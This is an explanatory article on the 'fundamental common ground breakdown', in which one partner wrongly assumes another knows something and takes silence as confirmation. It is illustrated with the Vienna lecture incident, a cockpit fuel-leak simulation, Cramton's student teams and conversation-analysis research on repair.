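# Fundamental common ground breakdown in joint activity

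## Joint activity, common ground and repair

A fundamental common ground breakdown happens when one partner in a joint activity wrongly believes that another knows something. The second partner is unaware of the gap and so does not ask about it, and the first takes this silence as confirmation.

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) named the pattern in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a chapter that appeared in print in 2005. The four researchers study how people think and coordinate in demanding work, with one another and with machines. They looked at relay races, highway traffic and high-school football coaching, and drew on earlier research into how teams lose track of who knows what. Most of their vocabulary comes from Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist who studies how two people hold a conversation. They warn that the analogy with conversation has limits, since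 a conversation has neither the split-second timing of a baton pass nor a leader giving directions. The core ideas still carry over well enough, and the cases need only a handful of them.

### Joint activity and the Basic Compact

Joint activity has two criteria: the parties intend to work together, and their work is interdependent, so that what each does depends in some significant way on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then paste the halves together have worked in parallel, which Klein and colleagues do not count as joint either. Their definition does not require a common goal. Drivers on a highway have no shared destination or plan, yet each relies on the car ahead not to stop suddenly for no reason, and all coordinate so that each can get home.

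People who work in this way hold one another to an agreement that they seldom put into words. Klein and colleagues call it the Basic Compact. It commits each party to relax some of his own short-term goals for the sake of the joint work, to act predictably, to look for losses of common ground and correct them, and to tell the others before dropping out. (A partner who leaves without a signal produces a special form of the breakdown.)

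The chapter's example is a convoy, adapted from Cohen and Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party behind Alice, who knows the way. Suppose a third person tells Alice that he wants to follow her, and Bob is not sure that she agreed. When she turns down a string of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and stop following, leaving her to circle back to look for him. Or he may make one wrong turn, and she may conclude that he now knows his way and drive on. Each would be interpreting the other's driving sensibly, given their own beliefs about the arrangement. If they had spoken before leaving, the compact would have obliged each to signal before heading off alone.

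### What makes ground common

Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines common ground as everything the members of a group take themselves to share, whether they know it, believe it, perceive it or assume it. In his example, Ken and Maggy, two friends in London, agree one morning to meet at the British Museum at noon.

Ken and Maggy need an agreement because matching beliefs are not enough for them to coordinate. If they never spoke, and each came to expect the meeting through a remark by a mutual friend, their beliefs would match and be true. But neither could tell whether the other had heard the remark, so neither could count on the other to turn up. Clark's condition for common ground therefore has two parts, the second of which turns their private beliefs into a mutual one. Each of them must believe (a) that they both expect to meet at the museum at noon, and (b) that they both believe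 this whole statement, including (b).

Some theorists prefer to write the condition out as a list: each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so on without end. For *n* people the first *k* levels of that list contain *n* + *n*² + … + *n*ᵏ propositions. Four levels come to 30 propositions for two people and 340 for four, and nobody checks that many before going to a museum. Clark finds a version by the philosopher David Lewis more plausible as a description of what goes on in people's heads. On this version a proposition *p* is common ground when there is some basis *b* such that

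1. everyone in the group has the information that *b* holds,
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has that information, and
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

For Ken and Maggy, *b* is the conversation they had that morning.

This version also helps locate the trouble, because people can be wrong about the basis. Clark (1996), in the chapter *Common ground*, imagines that he and his son each think they have an understanding that he will be home at six. Clark thinks so because he left a note that his son never read, and his son thinks so because he left a note that Clark never got. They agree about the hour only by luck. If one note had said seven, neither could have known that they disagreed.

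Nobody can inspect common ground directly. Each partner acts on their own belief about what it contains, and these beliefs can differ for a long time without consequence. In another of Clark's examples, a father and son find a shell on the beach. The father believes they have agreed that it is a snail shell, while the son believes they have agreed that it is a conch. The father discovers the error only when he later asks what the boy thought of the snail shell and the boy replies, "What snail shell?"

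Klein and colleagues follow Clark in dividing common ground into three components. Initial common ground is the general knowledge, task conventions, and knowledge of one another's training and habits that the parties bring to the activity. Public events so far are what the parties have been through together since they began, including precedents they have set and options they have used up (a surgeon cannot undo an incision). The current state of the activity is the scene as it now stands, like the position of the pieces in a chess game.

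An event that one partner misses damages both of the last two components. Monk, in *Common ground in electronically mediated communication*, gives an invented example. Anne, an architect, and Ben, her client, are discussing a house plan over a video link, and the drawing is too big for the screen. Ben scrolls to a south-facing bedroom, but Anne's view does not move, and Ben has no way of knowing that. His history of the meeting now includes an event that hers does not. They also differ about the current state, because each assumes the other sees the same view. Their initial common ground is intact, since they still speak the same language and know what the meeting is for, so nothing seems wrong until Ben says "up there on the left" and Anne looks at the wrong part of the house. Even then, they take some time to realise that they are talking about different things.

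Much the same thing happened to real users of Cognoter, an electronic meeting program that Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built in the 1980s. Monk describes how Tatar, Foster and Bobrow watched two groups of three long-term collaborators use it to brainstorm. Each person could scroll the shared display separately, and a large central screen might show yet another view. When someone referred to an item on the display, the others were often looking at a different version of it. Sitting in the same room did not help much, and may have made things worse, since people in one room expect to see the same things. The remedies the researchers proposed included a display that scrolls for everyone at once. This would improve what Klein and colleagues call observability, which is how far one partner can see what another is doing and is about to do.

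### Grounding and repair

Partners have to add to their common ground as they go, a process Clark calls grounding. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, illustrate it with a recorded conversation in which a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". On their account, the man had not succeeded in asking his question until she showed that she had understood it. Every contribution has two phases. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence that she believes she understands.

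Evidence of understanding may be negative or positive. "What?" and a puzzled look are negative evidence. A nod, an "uh-huh", unbroken attention or a fitting next remark, such as an answer to a question, is positive. Clark and Brennan argue that people who looked only for negative evidence, and assumed success when they found none, would often accept information they had little justification for accepting. In practice, they say, people look for positive evidence as well. Their argument applies fully to the breakdown, because silence is only an absence of negative evidence, and a partner who does not know that he lacks something has no reason to produce any.

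Positive evidence of understanding can mislead too. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states that a listener may believe she is in: she did not notice the utterance, she noticed it but did not hear it correctly, she heard it correctly but did not understand it, or she understood what the speaker meant. If she wrongly believes she understood, she will still nod sincerely.

Partners in a conversation try to reach the mutual belief that they have understood one another well enough for current purposes. This standard rises with the stakes. In the calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan discuss, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, whereas in idle talk a nod is enough. Two partners may also apply different standards to the same exchange, as when a father keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood how a machine works long after the child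 is satisfied. Because a stricter standard takes more time and effort, people settle for less than certainty, and some errors get through.

Koschmann and LeBaron (2003), in *Reconsidering common ground*, tried to apply Clark's account of contributions to a recording of an abdominal surgery, had difficulty, and concluded that common ground is a confusing metaphor that explains little. Their objection has some force against treating common ground as a substance that teams possess, but less against the narrower question raised by the breakdown, whether A was right about what B knew. An investigator can often answer that question by asking both of them afterwards.

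When partners do notice a difference in understanding, they can attempt repair, which means finding the difference and correcting it. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) studied repairs in which the recipient signals trouble and the sender fixes it. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, about one every 1.4 minutes. The signals ranged from a bare "Huh?" to a specific guess such as "she had a boy?" On average, the signal and the fix together were no longer than the utterance being repaired.

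People repair misunderstandings constantly and with little effort, but they start a repair only when a recipient senses trouble, so the count of repairs leaves out every misunderstanding that nobody noticed. In *Interactive repair and the foundations of language*, Dingemanse and Enfield (2024) describe repair as an "always-available fallback option", but it is available only to someone who knows they need it. The recordings were also of families and friends talking in person, and repair is harder at a distance. Clark and Brennan note that faults tend to snowball, because failing to understand one utterance undermines the next, and that relying on the other person to catch them causes serious problems in a medium like email, where an answer may come hours later.

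### The joint action ladder

Klein and colleagues also use email to illustrate Clark's joint action ladder. Two co-authors, F and K, have been corresponding about a paper, and F writes that the emails have confused him and that they need to talk. For this message to advance their work, K has to climb four rungs. He must first attend to it, which he cannot do if a virus has disabled his email. He must then perceive its contents, which he may not do if he has hundreds of new messages and opens this one only to see what it is about. Next, he must understand it. Finally, he must act on it, even if only by telling F which rung he has reached ("I can't open the attachment"). In *Using Language* (1996), Clark describes the top rung slightly differently, as success in a joint project, and holds that partners need to ground each level to succeed at the one above.

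K writes back that he has been feeling the same way and is free tomorrow afternoon. From this F can safely infer that K received the message and read it, and he has good reason to think that K understood it. Klein and colleagues call such downward inferences "usually benign". (The "usually" matters: K might have acted on a misreading, and then his reply would prove only that he had read something.)

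Upward inferences are unreliable. If F knows only that he sent the message, he cannot conclude that K has read it. If K answers "got it, thanks", F knows that the message arrived, but he would be guessing that K understood it. Brennan makes the same point in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* with two friends, Don and Michael, who are arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. After sending a message, Don still needs evidence that Michael has understood it, and he may telephone if no reply comes.

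Klein and colleagues describe the breakdown as a failure on this ladder, in which people take evidence from the lower rungs as proof that a partner has reached the top. They do not conclude that people should stop making upward inferences. Nobody has time to verify that every recipient has read and understood every message, and teams have to assume a good deal to get anything done. They must then watch for signs that an assumption was wrong.

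### How the breakdown differs from a gap in shared understanding

Partners often lack a shared understanding of the situation without having a fundamental common ground breakdown, because at least one of them knows about the gap. For example, a newcomer who knows that he missed the planning meeting will ask what the team decided, and a colleague who remembers that he was away will tell him.

In the fundamental common ground breakdown, one partner, A, holds a false belief about what the other, B, knows, and that belief affects how A interprets everything B does afterwards. If B makes an odd remark, A explains it in a way that fits the belief. The next oddity requires a more elaborate explanation, which adds to the distortion. According to Klein and colleagues, the discrepancy grows until the partners run into a coordination surprise, an event that makes no sense given what one of them believes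 about the other. The surprise can prompt them to look deeper and repair the difference, though Klein and colleagues remark that people usually first wonder whether the other person is stupid or crazy. Too often, partners discover the difference only after an accident.

A general instruction to share more information can close an ordinary gap in knowledge. It helps much less with a fundamental common ground breakdown, because A sees no reason to tell B something he is sure B already knows.

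## The Vienna lecture: how the breakdown works step by step

Klein and colleagues illustrate the breakdown with an incident they call the Viennese Waltz. Gary, evidently Klein himself, had given a presentation on decision making at a conference in Scotland, and an attendee asked him to give it again in Vienna a few months later. He had another commitment, so he arranged for a close colleague, Dave, to speak in his place. Dave was willing to travel but had no time to prepare a talk. Gary told him he only had to give the presentation Gary had used in Scotland. Gary then asked Veronica, his production associate, to give Dave the Scotland presentation, and she did.

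The day before Dave was due to leave, Gary stopped by and was surprised to find him under pressure, with materials still to pull together. He checked that Dave had received the presentation from Veronica. Dave had, but he said there were still big gaps to fill. Gary asked to see it, and they went through it slide by slide on Dave's computer. When Gary asked where the exercise materials were, Dave said that he knew nothing about them and that this was the part he still had to put together.

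Gary went back to Veronica, and they worked out what had happened. The Scotland session had included an exercise, with handouts in a separate text file. Gary had used "the presentation" to mean everything from that session, but Veronica thought he meant only the presentation file and had done exactly what she understood him to be asking.

Neither of them had any reason to query the word. Rygaev (2025), in *Two common grounds*, discusses a similar request, "Put this bag into my car", in which the speaker and the listener have different cars in mind. If common ground were a single shared store, it would contain neither car, so the speaker ought to explain which one he means and the listener ought to be puzzled. Rygaev proposes that each of them has a common ground of their own. The speaker's contains one car, so he sees no need to explain. The listener's contains another, so she puts the bag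 in the wrong car without asking. In the same way, Gary and Veronica each had a clear meaning for "the presentation" and took it to be the shared one. (Speakers in experiments also tend to overestimate how well their listeners have understood them.)

### The four steps

Klein and colleagues describe the breakdown as a script with four steps. The script fits both of Gary's mistakes, one about what Veronica understood and the other about what Dave had. The mistake about Dave nearly spoiled the lecture, so here A is Gary, B is Dave, and *x* is the knowledge that exercise handouts exist and belong with the talk.

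| Step | What happened | As nested beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A believes that B has some knowledge. | Gary thought he had asked Veronica to send everything, so he assumed that Dave knew about the handouts and had them. | Believes(A, Knows(B, *x*)) |
| 2. B lacks it and does not know that he is supposed to have it. | Dave received only the slides, and nobody had told him about any handouts. | not Knows(B, *x*); not Believes(B, Should-have(B, *x*)) |
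| 3. B therefore does not ask for it. | Dave set about filling the gaps himself. | not Asks(B, *x*) |
| 4. A takes the lack of a request as confirmation. | Gary heard no request and went on assuming that Dave had everything. | Believes(A, Knows(B, *x*)), more firmly than before |

The notation separates three easily confused things: what A believes about B's knowledge, what B actually knows, and what B believes he should have. If Dave had believed he should have handouts, he would have had an ordinary gap in his knowledge and could have asked Gary to fill it.

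To get from B's silence to his own conclusion, A needs another belief, which the script leaves unstated:

Believes(A, if not Knows(B, *x*), then Asks(B, *x*)).

Given this premise, A's reasoning is valid. B would ask if he did not know, and he has not asked, so he knows. But the premise is too strong because it leaves out whether B believes that he should have *x*. A can rely only on B probably asking if he does not know *x* and believes that he should have it.

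People have good reason to make this mistake, because silence usually means that all is well. In *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference*, the computational linguist Marilyn Walker proposes a "collaborative principle", which requires people in conversation to show as soon as possible that they have detected a discrepancy in belief. If everyone follows it, a speaker who hears no objection can infer by default that the listener has accepted what he said, and can drop that inference if contrary evidence turns up. But the principle covers only discrepancies that someone has detected, so Dave could follow it and still say nothing about the handouts.

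Dave knew that something was missing from the talk, since he was struggling to fill the gaps, but he didn't know that Gary had already written the missing part and meant him to have it. Step 2 in the chapter requires only that B not know he is "supposed to have it", so it covers Dave's case. A stricter condition, that B not suspect anything is wrong, would exclude it. The looser condition is enough to keep B from asking, because people don't request a document they think doesn't exist.

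With that reading of step 2, the incident fits the script closely. But it is a single anecdote, told afterwards by people close to it, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. Klein and colleagues list several causes of lost common ground, and they say that one of them, confusion over who knows what, came up often enough in the incidents they studied to deserve a name.

### How little silence proves

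A calculation with invented numbers shows how far A can go wrong. Suppose A starts out 90% sure that B has the material. If B has it, he says nothing to suggest otherwise 98% of the time. If he lacks it without realising, he still says nothing 95% of the time, because he has no reason to ask, though a chance remark may occasionally give him away. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, A's belief after hearing nothing should be

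(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.882 / 0.977 ≈ 0.903.

The silence has raised his confidence by less than a third of a percentage point.

Now suppose that B, if he lacked the material, would usually notice and ask for it, so that he would stay silent only 20% of the time. Then A's belief should be

(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.882 / 0.902 ≈ 0.978.

In the breakdown, A uses the 20% figure when the right one is 95%. He estimates the risk that B lacks the material at about 2%, when it is nearly 10%.

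How strongly B's silence supports A's belief depends on how surprising that silence would be if A were wrong. A post on the forum LessWrong, *absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit*, gives two examples. If buses are due every ten minutes and none has come for half an hour, you have strong evidence that they are not running today. If the police charge someone with a crime and he does not confess, you have only weak evidence that he is innocent, because guilty people often do not confess. A treats B's silence as strong evidence, as in the bus example, but it is closer to the weak evidence in the confession example.

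Repetition makes A's error worse. If he counts three silences as three separate pieces of evidence, his belief rises to about 0.999 with the 20% figure, but only to about 0.908 with the 95% figure. Even 0.908 is probably too high. If Dave has not heard of the handouts on Monday, he is unlikely to have heard of them by Tuesday, so his second silence adds very little evidence.

Usually A cannot tell whether B would notice a gap. If half of the people who lack the material know that they should have it and half do not, someone without it will stay silent 57.5% of the time, and silence should raise A's belief that B has it to about 0.939. But about 83% of the people who lack the material and say nothing don't know that they should have it, because most of those who do know will have asked. Waiting for questions therefore mainly removes the gaps that B would report, and waiting longer will not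 reveal most of the gaps that remain after a long silence.

### Silence in thirteen student teams

*The Mutual Knowledge Problem and Its Consequences for Dispersed Collaboration* (Cramton, 2001) documented how people misread silence when they work at a distance. Cramton studied 13 teams of graduate students, each made up of pairs from three universities, two in the United States and one in Canada, Australia or Portugal. Over seven weeks, each team had to think of an internet business, write a business plan, and create either an online shopfront or a presentation for investors. The students worked mainly by email and online chat.

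Cramton had 1,649 of their emails, printouts of most of their chats, and 26 papers in which her own students analysed important episodes in their teams. She looked for episodes of conflict, frustration or confusion and worked out what information each person had at the time, even checking whether the sender had typed the addresses correctly. The study is unusually relevant to the breakdown because she could compare what people thought their partners had received with what had actually reached them.

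Cramton found that silence had meant at least nine things during the project. A silent partner might agree, strongly disagree or not care. He might be out of town, busy with other work or having technical trouble. He might not know how to raise a sensitive subject, or might not have noticed the question or realised that anyone wanted an answer. All 13 teams had trouble interpreting silence, and she judged the problem serious in 46% of them.

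Students often took silence for consent when it came from disagreement or inattention. In one team, the American members discussed a Portuguese partner's business idea by email without copying her in. The team then voted for a different idea, and the Americans took the silence from Portugal as agreement. When they asked, their partners replied that the others had decided everything, that they themselves knew nothing about the chosen business, and that someone should tell them what to do. A student in another team asked whether she needed to submit anything for the team's home page before she left for spring break. Nobody answered, so she assumed all was well. After she left, her teammates began sending her terse requests for the address of her personal page.

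Unlike Dave, the Portuguese students knew what they were missing. They were waiting for someone to tell them, and they still did not ask. In terms of the calculation, even partners who are aware of a gap may stay silent much more than 20% of the time, so A can overrate silence even without the kind of breakdown in the script.

Silence was harder for these students to interpret than it is in most offices, because they could not travel or hold video conferences and had to pay for their own telephone calls. Cramton was the main judge of what each episode meant, although she checked her impressions against those of a research assistant and the students' papers. Since she had no comparison group of teams working in one place, she could not say how much of the trouble distance had caused. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025)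 found related trouble among people solving technical problems by text chat, where disruptions in the conversation often came from diverging beliefs and assumptions.

### Explaining away the anomalies

If nothing corrects A's mistake, he explains away each odd thing that B does, and his picture of B becomes less accurate. The Vienna incident ended too soon to show much of this, but it happened in one of Cramton's teams. Paul's mailing list mistakenly included someone from another team and left out his teammate Don. Paul sent six emails that he thought had gone to everyone. The person on the other team never told him about the mistake, and Don's emails were reaching him normally, so he had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. He then spent several hours investigating chat rooms and proposed one to the team. Within hours, Don proposed a different one without mentioning Paul's message. Paul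 concluded that Don resented him for taking the initiative.

Paul did wonder about the address and wrote to Don to check. Don did not answer, which offended Paul even more. But Don had seen none of the six emails. In Cramton's reconstruction, Don saw Paul as a teammate who had contributed nothing and had now sent a short note asking whether the address was right.

Paul eventually corrected the list and offered to send Don all the earlier messages. Yet in the paper he wrote after the project, he still described the episode as a power struggle and believed that Don had deliberately ignored his work. He had corrected his belief about what Don had received without revising the conclusions he had drawn from it. Cramton found the same pattern in other teams, and suggests that people find it hard to trace all the ways one wrong fact has shaped their feelings about someone.

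She also suggests why such explanations tend to be about character. Earlier psychological research had found that people tend to explain someone's behaviour by his character when they know little about his circumstances, and that they do so more when under a heavy mental load. A distant partner's circumstances are mostly out of sight, and keeping track of several locations is tiring. Paul could easily imagine that Don was resentful, but he would have had to work out for himself that Don had seen a different series of emails.

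Misreading silence makes it easier to explain an anomaly away. To continue with invented numbers, suppose Dave would seem overworked the day before his trip 30% of the time if he had all the materials, and 90% of the time if he lacked the handouts. If Gary's belief that Dave had everything was 0.903 before he saw Dave looking overworked, he should now put the chance that something is missing at about 24%, which is worth a few minutes' checking. If he had misread silence and raised that belief to 0.978, he would put the chance at only about 6%, and he might reasonably decide that Dave was nervous about the talk or busy with other work.

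### What exposed the gap in Vienna

Gary had arranged things so that Dave would have almost nothing to prepare. The coordination surprise came when Gary saw Dave preparing anyway and did not explain the workload away.

Gary's first check nearly misled him. He asked whether Dave had received the presentation from Veronica, and Dave truthfully said yes. Klein and colleagues point out that this answer reinforced Gary's mistaken belief that his request had reached the top of the joint action ladder and that Veronica had understood what he wanted. It showed only that she had sent Dave something and that he had received it. Both men said "presentation" but meant different things by it, so the question could not reveal the misunderstanding. The inquiry continued because Dave added that there were still big gaps.

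Going through the slides together worked better because both of them could see the actual file and combine what they knew. Dave could not have learned from the slides alone that Gary had written an exercise to go with them. Gary knew what the complete set contained, but he did not know what was on Dave's computer until he looked. He could then compare the two and ask about a particular item, and Dave's answer ended the misunderstanding about the handouts. Gary still had to go back to Veronica to find out how it had started.

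They caught the mistake in time, but only because Gary happened to stop by. Neither he nor Dave had planned a check before the trip.

### Reporting back and stating the purpose

An obvious remedy is for the recipient of a request to report back what she understood. Klein and colleagues imagine Veronica telling Gary that she received his message about helping Dave and sent Dave the presentation file named "Scotland", and giving the file's date. Hearing about only one file might have prompted Gary to ask about the other materials.

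Still, they doubt that reporting back would work well in general. Veronica would probably have reported in such detail only if she was unsure whether to send the text file as well, and then she would have asked instead. The breakdown affects people who are sure of what they have understood, and they have no particular reason to mention the detail that would reveal the error.

This objection is strongest when reporting back is voluntary. If Veronica routinely listed the files she had sent, Gary could notice that one was missing even if she suspected nothing. Her wording would still matter. Walker argues in *Redundancy in Collaborative Dialogue* that a paraphrase is stronger evidence of understanding than a repetition. Callers to directory enquiries can safely repeat a telephone number, because the operator will hear any wrong digit. But if Veronica had told Gary "I've sent Dave the presentation",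 she would have repeated his word, and he would have understood it in his own sense. "I've sent Dave the slides" would have been more useful.

Klein and colleagues think Gary could best have prevented the breakdown by explaining to Veronica that his overall intent was for Dave to run the same programme in Vienna that he had run in Scotland. She could then have compared what she was sending with what Dave would need, and might have realised that a file of slides was not enough to run an exercise. Stating the purpose lowers the 95% figure in the calculation, because a partner who has misunderstood is more likely to notice and speak up. Her silence is then better evidence that she has understood.

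The chapter does not test this remedy, and the incident suggests a limit to it. Gary had told Dave much the same thing at the start, when he said that all Dave had to do was give the Scotland presentation. Dave knew the purpose but still did not ask for the handouts, because he did not know that the Scotland session had used any. Gary would have had to mention them. Veronica was more likely to benefit from hearing the purpose, provided that she knew about the exercise or thought to check.

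## The fuel leak: a question that failed to expose the difference

Gary's first question to Dave got a truthful answer that nearly ended the inquiry. An airline captain's question was even less successful in a simulator study of pilots' decision making that Klein and colleagues retell. The researchers gave a crew an ordinary flight with one malfunction, a leak from the fuel tank in one wing. They had modelled the leak on a real event, but such leaks are unlikely, and when the crew spotted this one, they thought the fuel gauge was probably faulty.

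The captain reasoned that if fuel was really escaping, the wing would be getting lighter and the aircraft would handle differently. The first officer was flying, so the captain asked him, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said "No." This suggested that the gauge was faulty, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that they really were losing fuel.

### What each man had in mind

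The aircraft was handling poorly. The first officer was so busy keeping it straight and level that he had lost track of the others' discussion, and he assumed that the captain and the flight engineer knew about the leak. He thought the captain wanted to know whether he was coping, and he was, so he said no.

The captain did not yet know whether the leak was real, and he was relying on the first officer's answer to find out. He took "No" to mean that the aircraft felt normal.

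The case fits the four-step script best if A is the captain and the missing knowledge is the reason for his question. The captain believed that the first officer had followed the discussion and knew why he was asking. The first officer did not know, and did not suspect that there was anything to know, so he never asked "What sort of trouble?" The captain took the first officer's prompt reply as confirmation that he had understood. This is the only departure from the script, in which A takes silence as confirmation.

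The case fits less well with the first officer as A. He did wrongly believe that the captain knew about the leak, but the captain knew he was uncertain and tried to resolve it. The first officer failed to recognise the question as a request for something he knew. Each man's mistake kept the other's from being noticed. The first officer thought the leak was common knowledge, so he had no reason to hear the question as a test for one. The captain had no reason to explain the test because he thought the first officer was following.

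### What the video replay added

After the session, the researchers showed the crew a videotape of them trying to diagnose the problem. When the captain and the flight engineer saw the first officer say "No", they thought they had found the culprit. The first officer asked for the tape to be rewound and argued that the question was at fault. He said that he had answered honestly, because he could keep the aircraft level, and that the captain should have asked whether it was out of balance.

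The tape alone did not clear up the misunderstanding, since two people who had been in the cockpit watched it and concluded that their colleague had given a wrong answer. But it did establish exactly what each man had said, which they might otherwise have remembered differently, and watching it gave the first officer a chance to explain himself. His explanation calls for a little caution because he gave it just after the other two had blamed him. Part of it does not depend on his word, however. The researchers knew the aircraft was losing fuel from one side because they had put the leak into the simulation, and he was holding the controls.

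### Why the question had little diagnostic value

A question is useful for telling two situations apart to the extent that its answer would differ between them. The captain wanted to tell a leak from a bad gauge. A pilot flying a balanced aircraft would say he had no trouble, but so might a skilled pilot holding an unbalanced one level. Whether a pilot has trouble depends on his ability as well as the difficulty of the task, so the better the first officer flew, the less the captain could learn about the wing by asking whether he was having trouble.

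Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the problem. Suppose the captain initially puts the chance of a real leak at 30%. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how that estimate would change after each possible answer to his question, and after each possible answer to a question about what the first officer's hands are doing.

| Question | Says "no" if only the gauge is faulty | Says "no" if the leak is real | Chance of a leak after "no" | Chance of a leak after "yes" |
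|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you having any trouble?" | 98% | 80% | 26% | 81% |
| "Do you have to hold the wheel to one side to stay level?" | 97% | 5% | 2% | 93% |

A "yes" to the captain's question would have been good evidence of a leak. But on these numbers, only one in five pilots coping with a real leak would say "yes" to it, while 19 in 20 would say "yes" to the question about the wheel. After hearing "no", the captain should still have put the chance of a leak at 26%, barely lower than before. If he assumed that a pilot with an unbalanced aircraft would say "no" only 10% of the time, he would have put it at about 4% and looked for a fault in the gauge.

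The answer to the question about the wheel is an observation that the captain must interpret. Asking whether the aircraft was out of balance, as the first officer suggested, might also have exposed his false belief that everyone knew about the leak. Because of that belief, he would probably have found the question odd and said something like "Of course it is." The captain would then have learned about both the wing and the misunderstanding.

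The captain could also have said why he was asking. In *Reading Minds*, Albright recommends that pilots explain their intent when they give orders, and supports the advice with a 1986 NASA simulation that may have been part of the same research. Three Boeing 727 crews had a leak in the right wing tank. Each captain ordered the flight engineer to feed all three engines from the left tank, which would have kept the two sides as balanced as possible. Each engineer decided to use the right tank instead, hoping to burn the fuel before it leaked away. Two of the crews exceeded the permitted imbalance of 1,000 pounds, and the worst reached 5,000. Albright thinks one sentence about the heavy left wing would have cleared up the confusion.

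He also remarks that the need to burn fuel from the left may have seemed obvious to the pilots in front, whose control yokes were tilting, but less so to the engineer. If the captain had a yoke that moved with the first officer's, he could have learned more by looking at it than by asking about trouble.

### How people repair misunderstandings in talk

Conversation normally gives people several chances to catch a mistake like this. *Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992), a conversation analysis study of recorded natural talk, describes them. A speaker can fix a problem in the turn where it arises, or just after it. If he does not, the listener can use the next turn to ask what he meant. If she sees no problem, she responds, and her response shows how she understood him, so he can correct her in the turn after that. Sacks and Schegloff had observed in a manuscript from about 1971 that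 most repairs start in one of these three turns, with fewer starting in each later turn.

Schegloff uses the term "third position repair" for a speaker's correction of a mistaken response. In one of his recordings, a press officer at a civil defence headquarters asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. When he starts pointing them out, she realizes he is talking about shelters and tells him she means the roads.

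Sometimes the listener catches her own mistake one step later. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk, thinking he wants to consult it. When he asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one." This is called fourth position repair, and Schegloff had found only a handful of examples.

He describes these two positions as the last defence that the structure of conversation provides for mutual understanding. Both depend on people building on what the other has just said, which shows how they understood it. If neither person notices a mismatch by then, there is no further regular place for repair. The mistake may come to light if the original remark becomes relevant again, but that may never happen.

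In the cockpit, the captain could have made a third position repair as soon as the first officer answered, but only if he had seen that the answer rested on a misunderstanding. The press officer could see the engineer's misunderstanding from where the engineer was pointing, but the captain had no such clue, because "No" was a good answer both to the question he meant and to the one the first officer heard.

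The first officer might still have caught the mistake in fourth position. If the captain had said to him "So it must be the gauge", he could have realised what his answer implied. But he was absorbed in flying and had lost track of the conversation where the others were drawing that conclusion.

### Why a relevant answer does not prompt repair

Schegloff points out that someone who replies "Fine" to "How are you?" shows that she thinks the speaker has finished, that she heard a question, and that she knows what kind it was. The first officer's "No" likewise showed that he had heard a yes-or-no question and thought it was for him, but not what he thought "trouble" meant. A longer reply such as "No, I can hold it level" might have led the captain to ask why he needed to hold it.

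People normally move on after a prompt and relevant reply because it is enough for what Clark and Schaefer (1989) call "current purposes" in *Contributing to Discourse*. But here the captain was about to use a single word to decide between two explanations of a possible emergency, which called for a stricter standard than most questions do.

Another of Schegloff's recordings shows how a misunderstanding can surface when a question makes sense to only one of the parties. A man with a suspended driving licence tells a radio host that he works in a driving school. The host appears to take him for an instructor and asks what he does there. The baffled caller twice asks for clarification. The host says he is asking because the caller works in a driving school, and the caller replies that he is not an instructor yet. The captain's question caused no such confusion because it made sense to both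 men.

Frequent repair in everyday talk is therefore only partly reassuring. Dingemanse and colleagues studied 12 languages from eight families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found that 95% of repairs began within 4.13 minutes of the previous one, excluding repeated attempts at the same problem. The average was one repair every 1.4 minutes, or about seven in ten minutes. The crew could have repaired about seven other misunderstandings while they investigated the gauge and still have missed this one.

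The study also counted only repairs that the listener started, so it would have left out the correction that the captain needed to make. It did find that when the listener had been doing something else, the estimated probability that she would signal trouble with a general "Huh?", or something like it, rather than a more specific signal rose from 39% to 76%. But these listeners had all noticed a problem. The first officer was also doing something else, and he heard the question well enough to answer it.

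Schegloff argues that fourth position repairs are rare because earlier repairs are efficient and leave few problems to fix. He acknowledges in a footnote, however, that the absence of repair does not guarantee that a reply reflected an acceptable understanding.

He gives an example of a misunderstanding that every defence failed to prevent. During the Vietnam War, a radio host and a caller were discussing whether American forces might withdraw, and the host brought up the Korean War as a comparison. Both men then kept saying "there". When the caller said that the Americans were there on behalf of the United Nations, he meant Korea, but the host thought he meant Vietnam and called this a "cockeyed idea". Each was ready to believe that the other was ill-informed or ill-tempered, and by the end of the call they were almost shouting.

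The caller later rang back with a page reference from the *World Almanac*. They then discovered that they had been talking about different countries, and the host apologised. Schegloff notes that they got this second chance only because the conversation was on a call-in show. The airline crew got theirs only because researchers had filmed them and played back the tape. Ekberg (2012), in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, examines another case in which people dealt with a problem after the usual opportunities to do so had passed, and also describes it as rare.

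### Koschmann's objection

The account so far assumes that an investigator can tell what each man thought the other knew. Koschmann and LeBaron doubt such claims because they found Clark's model hard to apply to recorded talk in surgery. According to Nova, Sangin and Dillenbourg in *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, Koschmann and LeBaron complained that the model neglects the physical and social surroundings people rely on to make decisions. They also could not find common ground in the utterances they studied, and argued that a researcher cannot treat it as an empirical fact if nobody can observe it, even indirectly.

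An earlier analysis of a gall bladder operation shows the difficulty. In *Dissecting Common Ground*, Koschmann, Goodwin and colleagues (including Paul Feltovich, who co-wrote the chapter on the breakdown) studied a conversation among an attending surgeon, a trainee surgeon and a medical student at his first operation. The surgeons worked from a camera image on video monitors, and the trainee tried to show the student the cystic artery, which they had to identify correctly before cutting it. The trainee pointed it out six times before the student gave a tentative sign of recognition.

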